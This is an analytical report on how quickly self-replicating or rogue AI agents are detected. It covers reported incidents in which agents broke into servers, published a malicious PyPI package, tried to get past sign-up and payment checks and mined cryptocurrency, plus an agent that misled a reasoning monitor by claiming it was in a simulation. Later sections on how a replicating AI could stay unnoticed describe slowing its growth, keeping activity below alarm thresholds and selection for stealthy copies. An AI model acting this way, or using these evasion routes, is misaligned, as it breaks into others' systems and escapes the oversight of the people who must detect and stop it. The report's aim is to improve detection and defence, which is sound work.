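Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face probably did better partly because it faced hundreds of agents at once, whereas each run in Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent, and partly because it had software designed to connect weak signals. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the agent scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one, but scans are so common that few organisations would investigate another.

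Anthropic's later assessment of the models' behaviour reports a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first review missed this incident because the review did not cover all the transcripts in which models had internet access. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, so detection took between six and eight months. The agent was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's replication experiment.

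Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. One person would have needed more than 2,500 years to read the flagged transcripts at half an hour each, so a search on this scale is practical only if an AI does most of the reading.

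But an AI reviewer can be misled. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three original incidents. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen reliably blocked them. Monitors that examine a model's reasoning afterwards missed one incident, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. This is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's calculation, since its new system relies partly on what agents write about their own actions.

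Anthropic was also persuaded at first, and in July it explained the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. After closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It took a day to recognise that an agent had reached the internet and weeks to understand why it had acted as it did.

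### The package that PyPI removed within about an hour

PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, stopped part of one Anthropic incident much faster. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package there, and according to Anthropic, PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

That is an average of one system every four minutes, so most of the harm could already have been done before even this quick response. One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent obtained credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's systems.

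PyPI removed the package as malware without needing to establish whether a person or an AI had written the code. But nobody connected the package with Claude until Anthropic's review in July. If the agent had also been making copies of itself elsewhere, removing the package would not have revealed them.

The same incident is a rare case of an agent facing the sign-up checks that a replicating AI might face. To publish the package, Claude needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. The email services it tried first required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried to pay for one, looking for cryptocurrency and trying to use credentials for online payment services. These attempts all failed, and it eventually registered with a different email provider.

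The sign-up and payment checks slowed the agent down but did not lead to its detection. The companies might have kept records of the rejected attempts, but an abandoned registration or failed payment would have seemed ordinary, and there was no account or completed purchase to investigate.

### Mining alerts at Alibaba

ROME, an agent developed by an Alibaba-affiliated team, tried to mine cryptocurrency during training. According to the team's technical report, a cloud firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers' own measurements of the training had not alerted them.

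The researchers first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, such as a configuration error or a break-in from outside. The violations recurred across several training runs, with no obvious pattern in their timing. They then compared the alert times with records of the agent's activity and found that the traffic coincided with actions the agent had chosen to take.

The developers' first explanation was reasonable, since criminals usually cause such traffic, but it delayed the correct answer until the alerts had recurred. The report doesn't give the dates needed to calculate the delay. It does suggest that other developers could quickly check any security alert from a training server against the agents' activity logs before looking for an outside intruder.

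In June, staff at OpenAI knew that the port sweep came from an AI agent but underestimated how serious it was. Better tools for telling AI agents from people would have made no difference there, although they would have helped at Alibaba.

### Would an investigation have found the agents?

METR judged in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* that the agents available in February and March could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. Most of the later evidence fits that judgement. OpenAI's responders found the message board when they looked into the June alert, and Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting its search.

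However, METR's judgement applies only once someone has decided to investigate, a step that took months at Anthropic. OpenAI's June investigation found the agents but did not stop them. METR was also considering large deployments, whereas the checkpoint found on 29 July produced little traffic and Anthropic's fourth incident was a single run. Investigations already under way missed both, although neither involved an agent trying to hide. METR's conclusion was also about the models of early 2026 and may no longer hold for their successors.

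### The measured delays

Each delay in the table runs from the first known trace to when someone recognised the problem. For Hugging Face and PyPI, the delay also includes the time taken to stop the problem.

| Incident | First trace | First alert | Recognition | Observer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board and internet access | 20 April | None reported | Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | About 5 weeks |
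| Takeover of OpenAI's package service | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | OpenAI's responders | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents back on the internet | 8 July | 19 July | 20 July | OpenAI's responders | 12 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | Under 2.4 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | None reported | 24 July | Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks |
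| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | None reported | August | Anthropic | 6 to 8 months |
| Malicious package | Upload to PyPI | Within about an hour | As malware, within about an hour; as Claude's work, 24 July | PyPI, then Anthropic | About an hour for the malware |
| ROME | No date given | Firewall alert, no date given | After repeated alerts | Alibaba-affiliated team | Unknown |

Organisations that were defending their own systems with automated checks detected incidents fastest, while developers that had complete records but were not searching them took the longest.

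If an AI's population doubled every three days, defenders would have 4.3 days to remove each copy. Hugging Face and PyPI responded within that time, but the other observers with known delays did not. If the population doubled every 53 minutes, the limit would be 76 minutes, which only PyPI's automatic removal would have met.

Some of the longer delays might overstate how long a replicating AI would go undetected. Anthropic's agents worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run and then stopped, so for most of those months there was no ongoing activity to detect. An AI that kept replicating would keep producing new traces that someone could notice. However, the table can include only incidents that somebody eventually found, so it could also understate typical delays. The January incident was discovered because Anthropic was preparing transcripts for an outside investigation.

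Transcripts also made the developers' discoveries possible, but nobody would have transcripts from a copy running its own weights on a hijacked server. The server's owner would be in a similar position to the organisations that Anthropic's agents broke into. The two that Anthropic reached learned of the break-ins from Anthropic.

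## From one company's alert to a shared warning

When no developer has transcripts to search, several companies may each hold a piece of evidence that looks harmless on its own, and someone has to combine them. The evidence on how well that would work comes from the texts of reporting laws, cyber-security practice and the first weeks of COVID-19.

### Three fragments that only work together

Suppose a replicating AI controls 10 of the 10 million accounts at several cloud companies. It opens each account in a new name, pays for all of them from one source, and copies its weights to each new server from one it already rents at another company. The numbers in the table are invented.

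| Observer | What it sees | Rogue accounts | Harmless accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | A new customer runs one GPU day and night | 9 | 100,000 |
| Bank or payment company | One payer covers accounts in several names | 8 | 20,000 |
| Internet carrier | A very large file arrives from a server rented elsewhere | 8 | 20,000 |
| All three together | All of the above | About 6 | Fewer than 1 |

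None of the three companies could act alone, because even the bank's and the carrier's lists each contain 2,500 harmless accounts for every rogue one. If those two compared their lists, they would find about 6 rogue accounts and 40 harmless ones on both. If the cloud company also shared its list, about 14 in 15 of the accounts on all three would be rogue.

Those figures treat the three signs as independent, but a company that resells GPUs might pay for many customers' accounts and also move models between providers. If a tenth of the harmless accounts with the payment pattern also received such a file, the final list would contain about 20 harmless accounts. Somebody could still check a list of 26 accounts in a day or two.

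Matching the records is harder. The carrier knows internet addresses but not the customers using them, and the bank can identify who paid a cloud company but not which server they rented. Only the cloud company can connect an address to a payment. It would have no reason to try unless one of the others contacted it, and by then the carrier might have deleted its traffic records. OpenAI and Hugging Face could link their investigations in July because the same credentials appeared in both.

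### Who has to report, and when the clock starts

Several laws now require companies to report AI or cyber-security incidents. The reporting deadlines all run from when someone discovers or recognises the incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to detect one.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | AI developers that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Voluntary |
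| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 in the same emergency | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Clouds, data centres, carriers and others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | In force through national laws |
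| EU's DORA regulation | Banks and payment companies | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | In force |
| US critical infrastructure law (2022) | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours | Needs a final rule to take effect |

The EU code, written for developers of general-purpose AI models, is the only one of these that explicitly covers an AI stealing its own weights. Its safety chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and the removal of weights from secure storage, whether by a thief or by the model itself. A developer must report even if it only suspects,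 with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

The code's five-day limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 25 July, two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face began. Anthropic's staff found its January incident in August, so a report could have met the deadline more than six months after the event.

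Developers don't have to follow the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since 2 August 2026. The category for stolen weights hardly applies to a model that anyone can download, since its weights were never in secure storage. If such a model broke into servers to spread, its developer might have to report a cyberattack, but would first have to learn that the model was involved.

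California's law defines reportable incidents much more narrowly. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) makes stolen weights or loss of control reportable only if someone dies or is injured. A developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If there is no harm, the developer has to report only when a model deceives it to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI could copy itself onto thousands of servers without meeting any of these conditions.

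SB 53 probably wouldn't cover a small model anyway, because it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 600 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. The law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

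The attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53, but the law did not apply to it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The article also reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such monitoring would address the delay before discovery, which a shorter reporting deadline cannot.

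New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. This makes it harder for a company to put off reporting by continuing to investigate. But the law firm Davis Polk notes that New York otherwise defines an incident the same way as California, so a developer probably wouldn't have to report an AI that spread without hurting anyone there either. In Illinois, the 72 hours also start at reasonable belief, and developers must tell both the attorney general and a state agency, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on the other two.

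Congress might replace all three. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make developers report safety incidents and bring the states' frontier laws under federal control. The bill had not passed by the start of December, and Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic sponsor was then rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws.

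None of the state laws requires a cloud company, bank or carrier to report a suspicious customer. Cybersecurity law covers many of these companies, but mainly for incidents that affect their own services. Under NIS2, an incident is reportable only if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. A customer who pays the bill and runs a model day and night causes none of these. If an AI hijacks a small firm's server, the firm may be too small for NIS2 to apply.

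The 2022 US law on critical infrastructure depends on a rule that the cyber-security agency CISA postponed from October 2025 to at least May 2026. Listed companies must separately disclose a cyber-security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, which the hijacking of a single GPU would rarely be.

The reports also go to governments, not to the other companies that might have matching evidence. California can pass them to federal and state agencies, and New York can pass them to other government bodies, but neither state's law requires anyone to warn cloud companies. Both states exempt the reports from public disclosure. California will publish annual anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, which will be far too late to help anyone find copies that are still spreading.

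### How companies share warnings now

Companies can also warn one another voluntarily. The most basic method is to email the abuse address that most networks publish. A hospital that traces an attack to a rented server can write to the cloud company, which may close the account within hours or ignore the message. Industries have information-sharing centres, where members circulate the addresses and methods of known attackers. Banks and technology companies have separate centres, so a warning about a payment and a warning about a server may never reach the same analyst.

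AI developers set up their own channel in 2025, when members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses specific to advanced AI. Amazon is also a member, so the forum includes some of the largest cloud providers. It does not include the banks, carriers and small GPU markets that might hold the rest of the evidence.

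US banks can also legally share information with one another about suspected money laundering, and are protected from liability when they do. That could help two banks notice that they have the same payer, but the arrangement does not include cloud companies. Banks are also not allowed to tell cloud companies about any suspicious activity reports they have filed.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators", such as signs that someone is scanning a network or defeating its security. The law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress revived it only for short periods. A draft federal bill in June 2026 would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The sponsors split that draft into separate bills, and Saxena reports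 that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Even when the law is in force, it applies more clearly to an AI that hijacks computers than to one that rents them. The address of a machine that is breaking into servers is plainly a threat indicator. It is less clear whether a company could share the name of a customer whose only unusual behaviour was to rent one GPU and receive a large file.

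After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. Because a full investigation could take weeks or months, METR also suggests narrower ones so that the basic facts can be published sooner. A cloud company looking for copies of a model would find an attacking server's address on the first day more useful than a complete account of why the model acted two months later.

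### What public conversations can reveal

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, avoids the problem of private records by collecting conversations with chatbots and AI agents that people post on X. It looks for cases in which the AI appears to deceive its user or pursue a goal of its own. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it found 698 credible incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts, or about one in 260. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold over that period. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice the June figure.

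The increase is concerning, but it doesn't measure how often AI systems misbehave. More people were using agents by July, and the news about Hugging Face may have made them more likely to post about strange behaviour. Some posts may also be jokes or advertising. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed an investigator who pointed to a social network supposedly populated by AI agents, where people turned out to be running or directing many of the accounts.

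For replication, the main limitation is that somebody has to see the conversation and post it. A user might notice a coding agent copying its files to another server and share the transcript the same day, long before a bank or carrier suspected anything. Once the copy was running on the other server, it would have no user to notice and report what it did. The Observatory could therefore catch a careless first attempt, or show that a new model had started trying to copy itself, but it would probably miss the spread that followed.

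### A proposal for an independent monitoring body

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would combine public evidence like this with whatever companies and governments were willing to share. It would be federated, with government institutes, universities, charities and individual investigators all contributing under common standards. AI would sort the large volume of material, and people would judge what it flagged. Government AI safety institutes, some of which already test unreleased models, would be the link to companies' private data.

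The proposal has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects public information on nuclear activities to supplement its inspections, and disease surveillance relies on networks of clinics that each report a few cases. But the proposed body would lack the legal rights of access that the nuclear agency's inspectors have. In the example with three fragments, all the evidence was private, so the body could identify the AI only if the companies chose to share their records.

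Bollinger and colleagues think cloud companies are unlikely to share data, because sharing offers them little commercial benefit and could expose customers' secrets. They see regulation as the only realistic way to widen access in the long run. A method called private set intersection could reduce the confidentiality problem, since it lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. Scrambling internet addresses with an ordinary hash function would not be enough, because anyone could scramble all 4.3 billion older-style addresses and compare the results. The companies would still need to agree on what to put on the lists.

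The proposed budget is about $50 million for the first two to three years, mostly from charitable foundations. That is much less than banks spend on preventing financial crime, but it excludes companies' costs of preparing data and answering questions. Foundations can lose interest, and they are not accountable to voters. Bollinger and colleagues would limit how much any one donor or region could contribute, and they warn against taking AI companies' money through an intermediary.

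Competition law is another obstacle. If rival cloud companies exchange customer records and then all refuse the same customer, their refusal may look like an illegal boycott. The 2015 US law exempts the sharing of threat indicators from antitrust rules but, like its protection against lawsuits, this exemption might not cover information about a customer who had merely behaved oddly. It would be safer for the body to pass on the evidence and let each company decide what to do about its own customer.

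A shared warning could also help the AI. If the body published the payment pattern that had revealed ten accounts, the remaining copies could start paying from separate sources. Bollinger and colleagues would publish their general methods and restrict the details to trusted practitioners. But they also want wide participation, and each additional participant could leak the details. They expect the body to become a target for spies and possibly for AI systems.

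The body would only monitor, leaving others to respond. Bollinger and colleagues fear that an organisation trying to do both would do neither well. Separating the two could slow the response, though, because the body would have to persuade a company to act on evidence the company might not be allowed to see in full. OpenAI's responders had complete access in June and still let the test continue.

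### The 24-hour rule for disease outbreaks

Public health already has a version of this system. Under the International Health Regulations, a country that learns of an urgent health event has 48 hours to assess it. The country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Countries must report a few diseases, including SARS and smallpox, regardless of these criteria.

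This time limit also starts after recognition. But unlike the AI laws, the regulations let WHO act on unofficial reports, such as a news story or a doctor's post, and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country then has 24 hours to give a first reply. California and New York let members of the public report an AI incident, but the reporting rules give neither state's office a comparable right to question a cloud company.

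That feature mattered for COVID-19. A doctor in Wuhan reported unusual pneumonia cases on 27 December 2019. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the city health commission's website and a post on ProMED, a disease-reporting service, before receiving formal notification. It asked China for verification on 1 January and got the information on 3 January, later than the rule allows. It declared an international emergency on 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at least a week earlier, and that many countries then waited through February to see what would happen.

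Governments have a reason to delay reporting an outbreak, because a report can bring travel bans and lost trade. A cloud company might similarly worry about losing customers if it reported a replicating AI on its servers. But most of the delay before the emergency declaration came after WHO knew about the outbreak. If an AI's copies doubled every three days, they would have doubled once in the four days before WHO found out and ten times in the thirty days between then and the declaration.

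## Whether a replicating AI could stay quiet

A shared warning system is useless until somebody notices a first case. Many security specialists expect that somebody would notice a replicating AI early. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Replication needs resources.
2. Every resource has an owner or seller who records its use.
3. The records differ from those of ordinary use.
4. Someone examines the records in time.
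5. Finding one copy leads to the others.

If all five premises are true, the AI won't spread far. Nobody has tested the argument on a real case, so the evidence comes from experiments, cybercrime and arithmetic. Even if each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. But the AI has to avoid notice on every machine it uses, because detecting one copy is enough if that copy leads observers to the rest.

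### Resources and their owners

An AI needs computing power for as long as it runs, so a single theft is not enough. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) simulated a fleet of servers that rented more servers with bitcoin. Without income, the fleet spent its starting money and expired on a predictable schedule. To survive, it had to earn at least the daily rent on all its servers. For 100 copies of a small AI model on rented GPUs, that would be $2,400 to $4,800 a day, and each payment would leave a record.

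But the amounts are tiny compared with the supply of GPUs. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and typical prices that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped in four years. A thousand copies using one GPU each would take up at most one in 15,000 of them.

An agent that relies on somebody else's model needs even fewer resources. *Personality self-replicators* considers agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. About 50 kilobytes of text files define such an agent, and free hosting services can run it. These small requirements make the agent harder to notice, but whoever runs the model can still cut off its access.

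Large data centres are the most likely to keep good records. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that relatively few of them hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Their owners charge for it, so they have good reason to measure its use.

Elsewhere, the records may be missing or nobody may feel responsible for them. Barnett notes that smuggled chips can lack the formal records that investigators use to trace hardware. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the chips' owner would probably notice an intruder, but would be unlikely to call the police. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another gap, a "shadow population" of agents that a company believes it has already shut down. The owner of a television box keeps no records. An internet provider or electricity company may have some, but they are much less detailed than a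 data centre's.

### Records that look ordinary

Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too many resources. Given the file sizes discussed earlier, this is a good argument only for the largest models.

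*Personality self-replicators* argues the opposite. It describes an agent that harms nobody and uses few resources as "just another cloud-hosted web app that makes LLM calls". If so, even close monitoring of the server's activity would not reveal the agent, because there would be nothing unusual to see.

However, an AI without permission or a legal identity usually has to do something that a lawful agent does not, such as break into a server, open an account under a false name or cheat someone out of money. Those acts are more likely to stand out than the inference that follows them. An AI that hijacks machines is therefore more likely to be noticed than one that earns its money honestly and rents from a company that doesn't check who its customers are.

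Even a clear record is useless if nobody reads it. Hugging Face and PyPI examined their records quickly, while Anthropic did not examine its transcripts for months. Reading logs is becoming cheaper because AI can do most of it, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts showed, so companies can make a timely check more likely by paying for it. They have less control over whether the records look unusual, and a replicating AI's records stand out less as lawful agents sign in, make payments and start servers more often. Which of these changes matters more will probably vary by observer, because cheaper reading helps a developer with full transcripts most and a bank that sees only payments least.

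### From one copy to the others

If investigators capture a copy, the machine it ran on may hold the agent's prompt and stolen passwords. The machine's logs and network connections could also lead them to other copies.

Some trails will be incomplete. In most of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the weights went directly from one machine to the next, but in a few the agent decided by itself to download them from Hugging Face. In those runs, the two machines were still connected by the break-in but not by a transfer of weights.

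In the earlier example with a three-day doubling time, the AI had a median of 15 copies when someone first detected it. If investigators have a 90% chance of finding each of the other 14, they have only a 23% chance of finding them all. One missed copy could produce 15 again in 12 days.

Even a large law enforcement operation may not permanently stop a malicious program. According to *Personality self-replicators*, agencies from eight countries seized the servers of the malicious program Emotet and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. Emotet had criminals who could rebuild it, whereas a replicating AI would not need human help if one working copy survived.

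Investigators also need someone to act on what they find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that once a population of replicating AIs is running across many organisations, no party has the authority to shut all of it down. Barnett adds that even if every copy of a model were gone, nobody would know how to verify it. Training normally leaves saved versions on many chips, and anyone with access can copy them. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Even those might fail, for example because some data centres are shielded against the pulse.

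Defenders can shrink the population without finding every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than the copies replicate. The first captured copy may help by showing them what to look for. A few dormant files that nobody can account for are also much less dangerous than a growing population. Finding one copy wouldn't necessarily end the problem, but it could plausibly shorten the life of the remaining copies.

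### A new danger or a familiar botnet

In its 2024 threat model, METR concluded that hidden clusters of computers run by capable agents would be impractical to shut down, though the authors disagreed about whether weaker agents would reach a large scale in the first place. METR found in 2026 that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, but that finding concerned machines the AI companies controlled, so it does not contradict the earlier conclusion.

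In October 2026, Anthropic was also more concerned about removing such an AI than about detecting it. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the AI would have "no centralized point to shut off". The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the AI to spread more slowly than some conventional malware, but to keep spreading if each hijacked device infected enough others.

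The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a much more conspicuous threat. In a September essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and the AI would not stay quiet for long. Both warnings can be right only if they concern different stages or different AIs. Anthropic suggested that slow replicators would be a "bellwether" for faster and more aggressive ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026). It thought a realistic worst case might combine several models, types of hardware and ways of spreading.

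Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis, and saw signs of "vendor exaggeration" in an otherwise interesting technical paper. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver accepted that the conditions were artificial but found it worrying that a worm could improvise ways to hijack devices. Li also thought there might be no single place to shut it down.

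Michael Bailey, who co-wrote the study of Mirai, expects self-replicating models to appear. He told Engadget that they would "change the economics between attackers and defenders" without doing anything new. In Bailey's view, a real AI botnet might install only a small coordinating program on most devices and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. If so, defenders would gain more by targeting the machines that send the instructions than by targeting the devices.

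Bailey recommends the usual remedies of fixing known weaknesses, isolating devices and using good passwords. Anthropic makes similar suggestions, including laws like Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords and having internet providers limit infected customers to a short list of safe websites, which worked well against Mirai. These measures would help even if no one could tell an AI botnet from an ordinary one.

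The disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, would have expected the danger by the summer of 2027, only about half a year later than Anthropic did. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was more cautious about whether it would happen at all, saying in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

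Martin is right that the experiments did not demonstrate a crisis, but they leave open whether a more capable AI could stay hidden. Bailey's point about economics may matter more here. Human criminals need a botnet to pay for their time. An AI that costs little to run could spend days on a single device and, unlike Kimwolf's operators, would not have to sell access or attack websites.

### Slower growth and the chance of notice

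An AI that uses fewer machines and spends less is less likely to attract attention, but it also grows more slowly. As shown earlier, the number of copies at first detection depends on r/h, where r is the rate at which each copy makes new ones and h is the daily chance that someone notices a given copy. The next table starts with the earlier example, then shows the AI replicating at a quarter of its original pace.

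| Doubling time | Daily chance of notice per copy | Median copies at first detection | Median time to first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 in 90 | 15 | 12 days |
| 12 days | 1 in 90 | 5 | 26 days |
| 12 days | 1 in 180 | 8 | 36 days |
| 12 days | 1 in 360 | 15 | 47 days |
| 12 days | 1 in 900 | 37 | 63 days |

The slower AI always stays undetected for longer, but it has more copies when it is detected only if h has fallen by a larger proportion than r. If both fall to a quarter, the AI still reaches 15 copies but takes four times as long.

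Whether h falls that far depends on where the traces come from. A copy leaves some traces every day it runs, such as its rent and its use of the processor. It leaves others only when it replicates, such as a break-in or a new account. If h₀ is the daily chance that someone notices a running copy and c is the chance that someone notices each act of replication, then

h = h₀ + cr

and therefore

r/h = 1/(c + h₀/r)

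Lowering r can only make this ratio smaller. Suppose c is 2% and h₀ is 1 in 360. An AI that doubles every 3 days has a median of 23 copies at first detection. The median falls to 11 if it doubles every 12 days and to 4 if it doubles every 48 days, although in the last case nobody notices it for about 100 days.

Slowness alone therefore does not help the AI spread further before detection. It helps if the AI uses the extra time to make each step less noticeable, which also lowers c or h₀. It can also help if alarms ignore activity below a daily threshold, because h drops sharply there and an AI that stays just below the threshold may end up with more copies than a faster one. Observers can reduce this advantage by adding up activity over weeks as well as looking for peaks.

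Slow growth is also expensive for an AI that rents its machines. Each copy pays roughly $100 to $200 in rent for every new copy it makes if the doubling time is three days, and $1,700 to $3,300 if it is 48 days. The AI has to earn that money, which creates more records. It pays no rent on hijacked devices, so they suit a slow AI better.

All these figures cover only the period up to the first detection. If that detection doesn't help anyone find the other copies, the population keeps growing as long as r/h is above 1, and r/h is above 5 in every row of the table. A slow AI would then survive the loss of individual copies just as a fast one would.

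### The copies that nobody finds

The copies people detect may be a poor guide to the ones they miss. Suppose there are 1,000 copies that do not replicate. Of these, 900 are noisy, each with a one-in-ten chance of being discovered each day, and 100 are quiet, each with a one-in-300 chance. After 60 days, people have found and removed about 916 copies, 98% of them noisy. An investigator who studied only these would conclude that the AI was easy to catch, but about 84 copies are still running, and all but two are quiet.

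This happens even if no copy changes its behaviour. If copies differ and pass on their habits, the effect could build up over generations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference will replace the others. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that this will happen particularly easily with agents defined by text files, because any change to the files can alter how the next copy behaves. Copies with identical weights would still differ if they had different prompts or notes.

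However, selection favours the copies with the highest r − h, the replication rate minus the removal rate, and these are not always the quiet ones. If noisy copies double every 3 days without removals and quiet ones every 12, the noisy population still doubles about every 5 days with removals, and the quiet one about every 13. The noisy copies would soon be far more numerous, and people would keep finding them. Noisy copies disappear only if people remove them within the 4.3-day limit derived earlier.

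If a hidden population existed, there would therefore probably be some evidence of failed attempts or of clumsier related AIs. The models in Air and colleagues' experiments failed often, and an AI replicating in the wild presumably would too. No case has been confirmed, but people may have found such evidence without recognising it. PyPI removed Claude's package as ordinary malware, and the owner of a hijacked server could have done the same to a replicating AI.

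### What would count against a hidden population

Nobody has confirmed a sighting, but how strongly this counts against a hidden population depends on how likely one was to be discovered by now. Suppose someone initially puts the probability that a hidden population exists at 1%. If such a population would have had a 50% chance of being discovered by now, the lack of a sighting lowers that probability to about 0.5%. If the chance of discovery was only 5%, the probability falls to 0.95%, and if discovery was impossible, it stays at 1%.

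Because searches tend to miss the AIs that hide best, finding nothing is only weak evidence against a hidden AI, and it never makes one more likely. If someone responds to every failed search by assuming the AI is stealthier, nobody can test their claim, and surviving those searches should not make it more credible.

After outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others in November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact thought superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations instead pointed to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. Engineers could check the suggestion by looking for the causes of particular failures, which they could not do for an AI that had caused none.

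A claim about a quiet AI can still be tested if it includes roughly how many copies there are and what they run on. Security companies could re-examine hijacked servers they have already cleaned and look for model weights and agent harnesses that nobody installed deliberately. If they found none in thousands of cases, a large population spreading through such servers would be less likely.

Researchers could also measure how well the searches work. With the owners' permission, they could place harmless test copies on a sample of networks without telling the people who monitor them. The lack of real sightings on similar networks would be much stronger evidence that no copies are there if the monitors found 95 out of 100 test copies within a month, but very weak evidence if they found only five. The test would have to include quiet copies as well as noisy ones, because results based only on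 copies that are easy to catch would overstate how well the searches work.

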